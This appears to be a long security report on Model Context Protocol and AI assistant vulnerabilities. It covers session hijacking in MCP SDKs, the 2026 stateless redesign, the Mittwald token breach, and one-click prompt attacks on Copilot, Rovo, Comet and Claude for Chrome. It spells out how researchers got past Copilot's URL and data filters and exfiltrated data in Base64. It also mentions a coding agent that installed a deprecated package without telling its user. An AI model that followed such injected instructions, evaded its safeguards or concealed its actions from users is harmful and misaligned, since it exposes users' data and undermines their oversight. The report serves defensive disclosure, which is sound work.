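Npm has recorded more than 17.3 million downloads of these packages since July 2025. Mirrors usually download each version once, and the old servers no longer receive updates, so new releases probably inflate this total less than they did for postmark-mcp. But temporary build machines can download the same version many times, so the number of users is unknown.

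Pinning or freezing such a server would only preserve its flaws. Telling the agent to check first is not reliable either. In one session, the agent looked up the package, found that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user. Nadav Claude Cohen of Glow suggests that makers of coding agents have them refuse deprecated servers or warn the user, though this would protect everyone only if every maker did it. Meanwhile, companies can approve one server for each service, check whether npm lists it as deprecated, and use the hooks in many coding agents to block unapproved servers before they run.

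## Session hijacking in the Model Context Protocol: oatpp-mcp and the 2026 redesign

A company can choose a genuine MCP server, pin every package and still lose data if the server mixes up its users. Many people's agents may connect to one remote server at once, so the server must identify which requests belong together. Until July 2026, servers often did this with session IDs. An attacker who obtained someone's session ID could sometimes read that person's data or send false answers to their agent.

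### What a session ID did

In the November 2025 version of MCP, a client began with a handshake, in which it and the server agreed on a protocol version and a set of features. The server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request. The handshake was compulsory, but servers could choose whether to issue an ID (Vaswani, 2026, *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28*). Servers used the ID to find what they had stored for that client, such as a shopping basket or an open browser window, and to decide which connection an answer should go to. The ID was sent in a header, a labelled line that accompanies a web request's content, so the model never saw it.

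A session ID links a request to earlier ones but doesn't prove who sent it. Guidance from Model Context Protocol (2025) therefore prohibited servers from using sessions to authenticate users and described two ways to hijack a session.

The first is impersonation. An attacker obtains the session ID a user received at login and sends requests with it. The server checks nothing else, so it answers as if the requests came from the user. The attacker can then steal private data directly from the server's answers, without involving the agent.

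The second hijack injects events into the user's stream, the open connection on which the server sends messages to the client. It affects services running on several machines with a shared message queue. The attacker uses the victim's session ID to send a malicious message to one machine, which adds it to the queue. The machine serving the victim then collects the message and delivers it to the victim's client, where the agent may act on it. An attacker can also start a request and end it before the answer arrives. If the server lets clients resume interrupted streams, the victim's client may receive that answer instead. Some requests change which tools the server offers, so the victim's agent could end up with tools the user doesn't know about.

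Event injection delivers the attacker's text to the agent, as a planted email does in indirect prompt injection. It doesn't directly give the attacker any data.

### CVE-2025-6515: memory addresses as session IDs

Oat++ is an open-source framework for building web applications in C++, and its oatpp-mcp add-on lets developers offer an application's functions to agents. *CVE-2025-6515 Prompt Hijacking Attack* (2025) describes a flaw that researchers at the security company JFrog found in the add-on. oatpp-mcp used the memory address of each session's record on the server as the session's ID. Two open sessions could not share an ID, but when a session closed, the server often reused its memory, and therefore its ID, for a later one.

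To exploit this, an attacker rapidly opens and closes many sessions and records their IDs. The server later assigns some of these IDs to real users. The attacker then sends requests with the recorded IDs, and the server delivers the responses over the victims' open connections, along with those to the victims' own requests.

Most clients number their messages and ignore an answer with an unexpected number. This is only a partial defence, because the numbers usually start low and go up by one, so the attacker can send many answers with low numbers until the client accepts one.

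JFrog demonstrated the attack with a Claude client and a test server that suggested Python packages. The user asked for an image-processing package. The attacker's requests made the server supply a different package's name, and Claude showed the user that name and dropped the genuine answer.

JFrog's demonstration changed what the agent received but did not itself steal data. The attacker could not read the server's answers, because they all went to the victim. The demonstration covered the entry and takeover stages of the attack chain, but not collection or exit.

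A false answer could still lead to data theft. If the developer or a coding agent installed the suggested package, the package's code could read login keys on the machine and send them out. The answer could also contain instructions to collect private files and send them through another tool, if the agent had access to both. The attacker can only make the server return what its own tools or prompts can produce, so a server that looks up packages anyone can publish is more useful to an attacker than one that returns exchange rates.

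JFrog's *JFSA-2025-001494691* (2025) rates the flaw as medium severity, 6.8 out of 10, and offers no mitigation for oatpp-mcp. The attack works only on a server that uses an older type of MCP connection and that the attacker can reach over the network.

### Random IDs and stolen ones

MCP's rules already required session IDs to be unique and cryptographically secure, and oatpp-mcp broke them. JFrog recommends IDs with at least 128 random bits, which allows 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, different values. Suppose a server has 10,000 live sessions and an attacker makes a million guesses a second. The average time to hit any live session is

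2¹²⁸ / (10,000 × 1,000,000) ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁸ seconds,

or about 10²¹ years. Against oatpp-mcp, an attacker with a list of 1,000 reused addresses could try every one in a thousandth of a second at the same rate.

A random session ID offers no protection once an attacker has it, for example from a log file. GCVE's *GHSA-QVQR-5CV7-WH35* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, shows how much a stolen ID could expose. It describes a flaw in MCP's official software development kit (SDK) for the Ruby programming language. Developers use the SDK's ready-made code to build their own clients and servers.

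The Ruby SDK kept one stream for each session. In a demonstration, a second client connected with a stolen session ID, and the server replaced the victim's stream with the attacker's. The attacker then received all the tool responses meant for the victim. According to the entry, a victim would see no sign of the hijacking, although the test client did show a disconnection message. Version 0.9.2 of the SDK fixed the flaw.

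MCP's guidance recommended tying each session ID to a user, but when the Ruby flaw became public in March 2026, only two of the ten official SDKs, those for C# and Go, did so. The Python SDK instead blocked the Ruby attack by refusing a second stream for the same session. But MITRE's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) describes a related gap in the Python SDK that let someone with their own valid login send messages into another user's session if they knew its ID.

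Version 1.27.2 of the Python SDK compares the sender of each request with the user who opened the session. Anyone else gets the same "not found" reply as for a session that doesn't exist. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-60667* warns that this check can fail when many people connect through one shared application. Unless the login system also supplies each person's identity, the server recognises only the application and treats everyone using it as the same user.

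### The specification of July 28, 2026

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions as its first major change. The redesign also removes the handshake. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's details, so any machine running the server can answer it without a record of earlier requests.

Servers that follow the new version have no protocol-level session ID for an attacker to steal. The protocol's new *Streamable HTTP* rules also remove the main route for event injection, the general-purpose stream that stayed open between requests. The server now sends each answer as a direct reply to its request. Servers on older versions still have sessions and need the earlier protections.

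Servers that still need to keep data between requests now use state handles. A shopping server, for example, offers a tool that creates a basket and returns an identifier such as "bsk_a1b2c3". The model includes this identifier whenever it adds an item or checks out. The handle is ordinary text in the conversation, so the model can read it.

The maintainers removed sessions for mostly practical reasons. Alexander (2026) argues in the proposal for the change, *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, that server developers could not know what a session would correspond to. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, most desktop applications started one at launch, and web applications typically started one each time the page loaded. A shopping basket tied to the session, for example, could disappear before the next call, or every conversation in the application could share it. The Agentic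 AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, notes that instructions in one conversation could influence another when the two shared state.

Handles also let the model select what to share. Several agents working on one order can use the same basket while each controls its own browser, which was impossible when a single session covered both. A user who reopens a saved conversation the next day gets its handles back, whereas almost no clients could resume an old session.

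Alexander also argues that sessions slow agents down. A server could offer different tools in different sessions, so each new agent had to fetch every server's list of tools again. Twenty agents using ten servers needed 200 requests, but ten are enough if the lists don't depend on the session.

To make this possible, a server's tool list must not vary between connections or change as a result of a tool call under the new specification. This rule may also improve security slightly. The server in the Deadbugz campaign changed its tool descriptions after a client's third call, which would now break the rule. A malicious server can still do this, but a host that detects the change has a better reason to stop using the server.

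### Handles that attackers guess, read or plant

In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri agree that the redesign eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level. They work for Akamai, which protects websites and online services, and they are concerned that each server's developer now has to protect the state. If a server issues predictable handles and accepts them from anyone, an attacker can guess a valid one, as with the numbered expense claims.

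Zavodchik and colleagues raise a similar concern about the state objects that let a server pause a task. When the server needs an answer from the user, it can send the client a description of the task so far, which the client returns with the answer. Model Context Protocol's announcement of the change gives an example where the server asks whether to delete three files. The state object is a Base64 string that decodes to a step number and the three file names. The string is unsigned, so if a real server relied on one like it, a client could replace the names without the server detecting the change. A server can prevent this by signing the string or by keeping its own copy for comparison. They note that the specification tells developers to verify these objects but doesn't specify how.

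Backslash, which sells security software for employees' computers, emphasises that handles are visible in the conversation. In *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, Pik (2026) writes that anything in a conversation can end up in a support ticket, a Slack message or a shared transcript. Someone who finds a handle there can use it if the server doesn't check who is asking.

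Pik also describes planted handles, where a malicious tool result gives the model an identifier that the attacker controls. For example, an attacker could create an empty document on a shared service and plant its handle. If the agent then saves a customer list to that document, the attacker can open it.

These dangers are real, but Pik's comparison makes the old design look safer than it was. She describes session IDs as bound to the user or the connection, but eight of the ten official SDKs did not bind them to users. She also says an attacker needed access to the server's store of sessions, but against oatpp-mcp the attacker only had to open some sessions and record their IDs.

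The Python SDK has already had the kind of flaw that Akamai and Backslash warn about. OSV's *CVE-2026-52870* (2026) describes an experimental feature for long-running tasks that identified each task by a handle but did not record which client had created it. Any connected client could list other clients' tasks, read their results or cancel them. Random handles would not have helped, because any client could get the handles from the server's list. The July specification removed the listing function because, without sessions, a server cannot safely limit the list to one client's tasks.

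### Tying each handle to a user

Alexander had anticipated the objection that handles would end up in chat logs, and compared them to the web addresses of Google documents. These appear in browser histories and messages, but knowing one is not enough to open a private document, because Google also checks the reader's account.

MCP's current guidance applies the same principle by recommending that servers store each piece of state under both the user's ID and the handle. The server must take the user's ID from the access token it has verified, never from a value the client supplies in the request. If user 3 creates the basket "bsk_a1b2c3", the server stores it under "3:bsk_a1b2c3". When user 7 sends the same handle, the server looks for "7:bsk_a1b2c3" and finds nothing. The server has to make this check on every request, because an attacker needs only one tool that skips it to reach another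 user's state.

This protects against both guessed and copied handles. It also stops most planted handles, because the planted document belongs to the attacker while the agent is logged in as the victim. On services where users can share documents, an attacker could get around it by first giving the victim permission to write to the document.

Some servers have no login, so they can't tie a handle to anyone. Alexander accepts that anyone who obtains such a handle can use it, and recommends at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. (One format he suggests, UUIDv4, has only 122 random bits. In the earlier calculation, this would shorten the average wait to about 5 × 10²⁶ seconds, which makes no practical difference.)

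The check also does not stop an injected agent from misusing handles that belong to its own user. The agent presents the right handle with the right login, just as Larkfield's agent read the supplier records with the clerk's permissions. An attacker who steals the user's access token also passes the check.

### Answers sent to the wrong client

On October 20, 2026, the MCP project published five security advisories about its official SDK for TypeScript, a language widely used for web software. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that installing the new version resolves only two of them. For the other three, developers also have to change their own code or settings.

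| Flaw | Severity | Is the update enough? |
|---|---|---|
| One client's answers can go to another client | High | No, developers must change how they create the server |
| The server accepts tokens issued for other services | Medium | No, the new check is off by default |
| A single request can exhaust the server's memory | High | No, developers must set a limit |
| The client forwards private data when a server redirects it to another domain | Medium | Yes |
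| Experimental tasks are not tied to a session | High | Yes |

The misdirected answers come from the way clients number their requests. Every client built with the SDK starts at 0 and counts up, so two clients routinely use the same request numbers. This is harmless if the server handles each client separately. But if a developer created one server object at start-up and used it for every client, the SDK could match an answer to the wrong client's request, and one customer could receive another's records.

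This can happen without an attacker, and Cornelißen doesn't report any thefts. Tying handles to users would not prevent it, because both customers may be properly logged in and asking only for their own data. The mistake occurs when the server delivers the answers.

Developers who made this mistake were often following official examples. Until the fix, the examples in the SDK's official add-on packages for four common web frameworks and platforms created a single shared server object. Version 2.3.0 prevents clients from sharing a server object, so an affected server stops working after the update until its developer rewrites the code that creates it. The corrected examples create a new server object for each request.

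The project had dealt with the same problem before. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026), published that February, describes a leak between clients in versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the SDK, also caused by shared server objects. The leak was most common on servers that kept no sessions, so the July redesign could not be expected to fix it. The SDK's 1.x line has been safe since version 1.26.0, but the 2.x line had the flaw from its first release. Mistakes like this can spread widely, because developers download MCP's SDKs more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

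The second flaw in the table exposed Larkfield's salary records. Developers have to make two changes to turn on the new check, and if they make only the first, the server rejects every request.

The redirect flaw could leak credentials. A server can redirect a client's request to a different address, and the SDK's client followed such redirects even when the address belonged to someone else. It sent along the session ID and any custom headers, which often contain a service's secret key. Some redirects also made it resend the content of the request, including the long-lived tokens that applications use to obtain new access tokens. The updated client follows redirects only within the same site. Developers who can't rule out a redirect to an outside server also have to replace the keys, because the update doesn't invalidate keys that have already leaked.

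## Stolen access tokens: the Mittwald breach

Tying a handle to its user, as MCP now recommends, does not help once an attacker has the user's access token. In October 2026 an attacker stole such tokens from Mittwald, a German company that hosts websites for web agencies, and broke into 56 customer projects. The attacker exploited a flaw in Mittwald's MCP server, and nobody has reported any prompt injection.

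### How an assistant gets a token

Mittwald's customers manage their websites and mailboxes in a control panel called mStudio. The MCP server let an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT do this work for them. It had 116 tools, according to Mittwald's README. Mittwald's *How-To Playbooks* cover tasks such as managing database users, inviting members to an organisation, creating API tokens for other programs and setting up SSH, which gives remote access to a project's files.

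Customers connected an assistant using OAuth, a standard for giving a program access to an account without sharing the password. According to Mittwald's *MCP Integration*, the customer signs in with Mittwald in a browser and approves certain permissions, and Mittwald then issues the assistant a temporary token.

The token does not travel through the browser. The login server sends the browser to an address the assistant has registered, with a one-time code attached, and the assistant exchanges this code for the token. A safeguard called PKCE protects the code on the way. Before the login, the assistant invents a random secret, the verifier, and sends the login server only its hash:

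challenge = SHA-256(verifier)

To redeem the code, the assistant has to supply the verifier itself. The login server hashes it and compares the result with the challenge. Someone who intercepts the code can't redeem it, because they can't work out the verifier from the hash. But PKCE protects only the exchange, not the access token the assistant receives.

### From the first test to the shutdown

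*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (Marc David, 2026) summarises the timeline that Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published on November 7. The attacker first tested the flaw on October 21, an evening when many administrators were busy with PHP2Shell, an emergency involving the programming language PHP. From October 23, the attacker used the platform like a normal customer, registering test accounts and trying what Mittwald called simple injection attacks. Mittwald did not say whether these were prompt injections or an older technique such as SQL injection.

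On October 27 the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later, which suggests that the method was ready beforehand. The flaw exposed the session tokens of customers who had used the MCP server. (These tokens proved that a customer had logged in to mStudio, unlike MCP's old session IDs.)

Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour in one of its systems on November 4. It locked the attacker's first account, identified the MCP server as the way in and switched it off. At about 11:34 the next day it disabled mStudio logins and all SSH connections, according to CERT.at, Austria's computer emergency response team. It also blocked the projects that showed traces of the attacker and stopped accepting new accounts. Mittwald restored customers' access to mStudio and SSH on November 7.

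The attacker had therefore gone unnoticed for eight days. Mittwald says the preparations resembled normal customer activity. A stolen token makes detection even harder, because requests made with it appear to come from a customer who has already logged in.

### What the tokens opened

Each token gave its holder the owner's rights in mStudio, including access to every project the owner could open. The attacker obtained no passwords but did not need any. Two-factor authentication didn't help, because the service checks the second factor before it issues a token. Mittwald promised in its documentation that assistants would ask for confirmation before destructive actions, but a thief who uses the token directly in mStudio bypasses the assistant.

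The thief receives the data in mStudio's replies. Some of the projects showed traces that someone had retrieved files, databases or mailboxes, according to *Mittwald gehackt*, published on November 6 by the Swiss hosting company Cyberdine Systems. Mittwald informed the affected customers individually and said it had found no sign of their data being published. The attacker compromised 56 projects, but not all of them necessarily lost data. The number of stolen tokens may also differ, because an agency's token could open the projects of many clients.

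Mittwald revoked all the tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. It told anyone who had used the MCP server since October 27 to assume a compromise, look for unfamiliar SSH users and keys, and replace the credentials stored in their projects for outside services.

On the night before November 12, the attackers attacked again, this time through a flaw in the company's website. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports that Mittwald took the site offline and shut down mStudio and SSH again. The company found no sign that the attackers had accessed its internal systems, and customers' websites and mailboxes kept running. The next day it reopened everything except the MCP server, and referred customers to its command-line tool instead.

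Meyer had promised a detailed account of the first attack for the week of November 9, but it had not appeared by November 13. Mittwald had not said what the flaw was, or whether it was in the company's own code or in an open-source MCP library that other companies might also be using.

### Did the attacker use AI?

Meyer believes the attacker used AI because they moved through the system so quickly, sometimes with only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. Martin (2026) notes in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that conventional scripts are also faster than people. Mittwald offered no other evidence and did not immediately respond when asked how it had distinguished AI from a conventional script.

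Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had more evidence about an attack on one of its decoys, a fake MCP server with tools for obtaining cloud credentials and running commands. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that the intruder requested the list of tools and used the right one correctly within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. Its longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when it changed strategy. AWS argues that a script could have matched this speed but could not have called tools it had never seen. AWS still expressed only moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous agent.

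By that standard, Mittwald's evidence is weak. The attacker had six days between the first test and the break-in, enough time to write a script for the known steps. Logs that showed the attacker meeting an unexpected obstacle and getting around it within seconds would be more persuasive.

### A server flaw that affects agent users

The Mittwald breach did not depend on any mistake by the customers' assistants, so a more resistant model would not have prevented it, just as it would not have stopped postmark-mcp. Connecting an assistant to the MCP server was enough to put a customer at risk, because the server then handled a working token for the customer's account. Customers who had never used the server were not affected. An agency that used it also exposed its clients, who may not have known that an assistant was involved. Mittwald gave agencies template letters for notifying them.

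Attackers are looking for servers like this. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, July 2026) reports such scans in two weeks of logs from one small, ordinary web host. The security company Wiz also recorded credential theft in live attacks on its decoys, which imitated MCP servers and other AI software (eSecurity Planet, *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*, 2026). Thieves take tokens from other servers too. In ten days of November 2026, they exploited a flaw in common web software to collect 9,581 authentication credentials, including session secrets and OAuth tokens (TechRadar, *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers*).

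An attacker who controls an MCP server could also use it to attack the agents that connect to it. In August 2026 someone tried to write false tool definitions to another AWS decoy. The definitions contained hidden instructions for agents to send their credentials to an outside server. AWS thinks this was a trial run. The attacker never registered the definitions, and no agent loaded them. Nobody has reported anything similar at Mittwald.

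### Limiting what a stolen token can do

A token with **narrow scope** permits only certain actions or covers only certain data. Mittwald's documentation described its tokens as limited to specific permissions, but the stolen ones carried all of their owners' rights in mStudio. This may be because the limits applied to the token the assistant received, while the server used a different one to reach mStudio. Mittwald's README distinguishes the tokens that its login component issues to assistants from the Mittwald tokens that the component renews, but there is no evidence of which kind the attacker read.

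A token restricted to one project would have limited each theft to that project. The restriction also has to cover creating new credentials, because a thief who can add an SSH user or an API token no longer needs the original token. Broad tokens are common. Pluto Security's *Vicious Circle* points out that the official MCP server of CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software, uses a personal token that can start builds, begin rollbacks and read logs. commercetools (2026), which sells software for online shops, added a mode in which each user signs in and the agent gets only the tools that user is permitted to use, but the default is still a shared login with access to every configured tool.

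**A short lifetime** limits how long a copied token works. If tokens lasted an hour, a thief who copied one at the start of the Mittwald breach could have used it for one hour instead of up to 192. But a thief who can exploit the server repeatedly can get a new token each time the old one expires. So can a thief who steals a refresh token, the longer-lived credential a program uses to renew its access.

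**Binding a token to one service** makes other services reject it, even though it is genuine. This would have protected Larkfield's payroll records, but it would only partly protect a company like Mittwald. If mStudio rejected tokens issued for the MCP server, the server would need a second token to act in mStudio, and attackers would try to steal that one instead. Another safeguard ties a token to a secret key that its holder must use with every request. A copied token is then useless without the key, but this protection fails if the server stores the two together.

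**Revocation** cancels a token before it expires. It works only after someone notices the theft, which took Mittwald eight days. It also cannot undo what the thief did with the token, so Mittwald's customers had to look for added SSH users and replace database passwords.

The remaining option is to keep tokens out of the server's reach. Trend Micro's *Hardcoded Anmeldedaten in MCP als Angriffsziel* warns about a basic failure, in which developers write credentials into an MCP server's configuration files. A server with its own credentials can also lend them to strangers. In June 2026 commercetools fixed an MCP server that had used its credentials to answer callers who had not logged in at all. The new version rejects such callers and forwards each user's own token to the company's main system. (Servers that ask for no login are common: Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices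 & OAuth-Guide (2026 Daten)*, puts the share at 53% in an audit of about 33,000, though some may offer nothing private.)

If a server forwards tokens without storing them, an attacker who copies its database gets none, but one who controls the running program can still read each token as it passes through. Only customers who use the server during the break-in are then at risk. Forwarding can also conflict with the binding rule, because the MCP server has to accept a token meant for the system behind it.

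A stronger design keeps the tokens in a separate service that makes the calls and never gives a token to the MCP server. An attacker who took over the MCP server could still request harmful actions but could not steal the tokens, and shutting down the server would end the attacker's access. The separate service must then be protected, which is easier if it is much smaller than the MCP server and accepts only a short list of requests.

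### Credentials given to the wrong party

These controls depend on the right program having received the token. Two findings from late 2026 concern failures at that step. In September, a flaw in MCP's Python SDK allowed a malicious server to steal credentials. In December, Salt Labs, the research team at Salt Security, reported that open client registration could lead to account takeovers.

Open registration exists because the operator of an MCP server can't know in advance which applications will connect to it. Any application can register an address for receiving login codes and get an identifier in return. In the simplest attack of this kind, an attacker registers their own address, then sends the victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim signs in and approves the request, the login server sends the code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's application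 created the verifier.

MCP's security guidance describes a version in which the victim may not even see a request for approval. Some MCP servers pass logins on to another company's service and use one identifier there for all their clients. If the victim approved that identifier earlier, the service may not ask again. (Mittwald's server also let clients register themselves, but nothing connects this to the breach.)

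A malicious MCP server can steal credentials from a client. An MCP server that requires a login tells the client which login server to use. A client that doesn't check the address might send a secret belonging to another service to a login server the attacker controls. Clients can also leak credentials by following redirects, as in the TypeScript SDK.

The token controls give uneven protection against these two kinds of attack:

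| Control | Attacker registers a client | Client sends credentials to a malicious server |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Limits the damage, unless the victim approves broad permissions | Limits what a stolen access token can do |
| Short life | Little help if the attacker can renew the token | Helps with access tokens but not with long-lived secrets |
| Binding to one service | No help, because the token is for the right service | Stops use elsewhere, but not at the service that issued the token for itself |
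| Revocation | Works once someone notices the unfamiliar application | Works once someone notices, if it covers every stolen credential |
| Keeping tokens out of the server's reach | No help, because the attacker gets the token from the login server | Fails, because the client hands over the credential |

To prevent the first attack, the login server has to run checks before it issues a code. It can ask for approval of each new application and show the user where the code will go. Aleinikov's guide describes a newer form of registration that identifies an application by a web address where its maker publishes the application's details. An attacker can still register an application under their own domain, but cannot add their own address to the details published by a well-known company. The user still has to notice the unfamiliar domain, which is a weakness of any approval page.

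The client has to stop the second attack. It should record which login server issued each credential and refuse to send that credential anywhere else, whatever a new MCP server requests. Developers need to update every application they built with the Python SDK to the corrected version. Users can't make that change, but they can disconnect servers they no longer use and revoke those servers' access.

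## Links and clicks that take over a signed-in assistant

After a user logs in, the browser stores a token and attaches it to each request, so the website treats every request as the user's. An assistant working in that session has the same access. An attacker who can start a task in the assistant can therefore act with the user's permissions without stealing the token. Short token lifetimes make little difference, because the attacker doesn't need a copy of the token.

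Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its authority for the wrong person. An attacker can make an AI assistant do this through a link, or through a click that no person made.

### Reprompt: instructions in a link to Copilot

Many AI chat services let a web address contain a question, so a bookmark or a button on another site can open a chat with the question already filled in. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) demonstrates an attack that used this feature in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. The victim clicked a link to the genuine Copilot site, and Copilot carried out the instructions in the address as if the victim had typed them. The attack needed only that one click, whereas EchoLeak's attacker had to wait for the victim to ask a suitable question.

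The instructions were to add the user's name to an address on the researchers' server and open it. Copilot had two safeguards against this. It usually refused to open an address without a good reason, and it could remove private data from the address before opening it. The researchers got around the first safeguard by presenting the request as a puzzle about a picture of a bird. To get around the second, they told Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results. In a test with an invented secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request and sent it in the second.

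The safeguard covered only the first web request, probably for speed, according to Varonis. The attacker decided how many requests Copilot made, so the first could fail without stopping the attack. The safeguard might be adequate for an assistant that made only one request per task.

Varonis also added an instruction to continue with whatever the server sent back, so the link did not have to contain the whole attack. Each reply named the next piece of information to collect and the next address to open. The server obtained the user's local time and location, what Copilot had learned about the user, and a summary of their last conversation. An attacker could also adapt the questions to the answers, for example by asking about clients after learning that the victim was a lawyer.

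Someone who found the link afterwards could tell that an attack had happened but not what data it had stolen. The first prompt mentioned only a name, and the later instructions came from the attacker's server. The exchange continued even if the victim closed the Copilot tab. Varonis therefore argues that monitoring software on the victim's computer would miss the theft. A filter might still have caught the first prompt, because an instruction to obey an unknown website is suspicious whatever instructions the website then sends.

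Varonis reported the flaw on August 31, 2025, and Microsoft patched it on January 13, 2026, according to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*. Varonis recommends applying safeguards to every repeated and follow-up request.

### The same way into other assistants

Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies, but that product's search page had a similar weakness. In the demonstration in Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), one click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's title into the address of a picture. Microsoft converted Copilot's answers to harmless plain text, but only once each answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived and had already requested the picture. (The request went through Bing, an approved domain, much as EchoLeak's went through Teams.)

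Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how a link could run a prompt in Copilot Personal without the user pressing Enter, a requirement that should prevent such attacks. Ordinarily, a link only filled in the prompt. When the researchers asked Copilot why a link could not also run the prompt, its explanations mentioned an undocumented setting and the protections that supposedly disabled it, but the setting still worked. Adding this setting to the link made the prompt run as soon as the page loaded, and the prompt could search the Gmail, Google Drive and calendar accounts that the victim had connected to Copilot. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. Varonis reported the problem in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on August 18, 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence of real attacks.

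Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira and the document system Confluence, had the same problem with its assistant, Rovo. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) demonstrates a link that started a chat without warning or confirmation. The attacker did not need to know where the victim worked, because if the link left out the company identifier, Atlassian filled in the user's own. A built-in research tool that could browse the web by itself then sent the data out. The researchers took Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content containing personal data.

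Atlassian fixed the flaw before Varonis published it. The company compared the attack to phishing in a statement to SecurityWeek (*Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*) and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. But the link pointed to Atlassian's own website, so a user who checked the domain would have found nothing wrong.

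### CometJacking: from a link to the assistant's memory

Comet is a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, with a built-in assistant that users can connect to their email and calendar. *Is Perplexity Comet Safe?* (Gispan, 2025) describes an attack on Comet that researchers at the security company LayerX developed and named CometJacking.

This attack also began with a crafted link. Comet treated part of the address as a question from the user. Another part named the collection of information to search, and when the researchers supplied a name Comet did not recognise, it searched its memory instead of the web. That memory could include emails it had helped to write and meetings it had arranged. The link also contained instructions for the assistant to encode what it found in Base64 and send it to the researchers' server with a short program. LayerX built one demonstration that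 copied the victim's emails and another that copied calendar invitations.

Perplexity had tried to keep web pages away from the user's memory. For example, when the assistant summarised a page, it was supposed to use only that page's content. The link bypassed this restriction, apparently because Comet treated the link's text as the user's own question, and users are allowed to ask about their own data.

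A further check looked for sensitive data on its way out, but it did not recognise data encoded in Base64, which turns "Board Meeting" into "Qm9hcmQgTWVldGluZw==". ShadowLeak's instructions to ChatGPT used the same encoding. Perplexity could decode Base64 before checking, but an attacker could then request a different encoding, such as replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. It would be safer to stop anything from the user's memory going to an unapproved destination, because the software would not have to recognise encoded data.

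LayerX reported the attack on August 27, 2025. Perplexity replied that it could identify no security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". In October, *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (Perrigo, 2025) reported a different account that Perplexity gave to TIME. A spokesperson said that LayerX's report was poorly worded, that LayerX had not answered requests for clarification, and that Perplexity had later found and patched the flaw independently. The spokesperson also said that nobody had exploited it. The two accounts conflict over who was to blame for the delay, but in the later one Perplexity acknowledged that the flaw was real.

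### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is an extension, a small program that adds functions to the user's browser. It lets Anthropic's Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms there. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* notes that Claude is signed in wherever the user is, and that no setting prevents this.

Browser extensions can often run scripts on the pages a user visits, including Claude's website, claude.ai. In April 2026 LayerX reported that Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script on that site without checking whether the script was Anthropic's. LayerX called this flaw ClaudeBleed. Shrivastava reports in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix* that LayerX's demonstrations included sharing files from Google Drive, sending emails and extracting code from private GitHub repositories.

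In May, Anthropic limited outside scripts to nine built-in tasks. Scripts could no longer write their own instructions for Claude, but according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the change did not restrict who could start a task.

The company Manifold Security published a demonstration of the remaining gap in July. Claude for Chrome watches claude.ai for a click on a particular button, reads the name of a task from the button and opens a side panel with the matching prompt. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check. Another extension could therefore create the button, choose the task and click the button itself with six lines of code. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, their latest Google document with its comments, and their calendar.

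The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the current version of the extension and confirmed that the check was missing. The attack worked with all three Claude models that Manifold tried. Anthropic had written the prompt, so it contained no hostile text for the models to reject.

Manifold demonstrated the start of a theft but did not show data reaching an attacker. The prompts are fixed, so an attacker cannot add an instruction to send data. An attacker might instead email that instruction to the victim beforehand, for the assistant to read during the Gmail task, but Manifold did not report testing this.

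The attack also requires a malicious extension in the victim's browser. An earlier flaw in Claude's extension did not require one. Koi found that any website could give Claude instructions as soon as the user visited it, and Anthropic patched that flaw earlier in 2026. In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon as well as Claude's. Google has announced a ban on Chrome extensions that manipulate AI assistants, according to Playtech's *Breșă în Claude pentru Chrome*, though a ban does not fix the flaws in the assistants.

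### "Act without asking" and Anthropic's response

By default, Claude for Chrome asks for approval before it acts, so a forged click opens an approval box and Claude reads nothing until the user accepts. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", a mode for unattended work, the task runs immediately. Manifold rates the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with approval off. People who turn approval off presumably mean to approve in advance the tasks they start themselves, but the extension could not distinguish those tasks from ones another program started.

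Manifold also found that the side panel could open directly in this mode if its address contained a certain setting. A red warning appeared, but only after the session had begun. Only Claude for Chrome could create such an address, so an attacker would need to find another flaw to use the setting. If they found one, the forged click would not produce an approval box, even for users who had never turned approval off.

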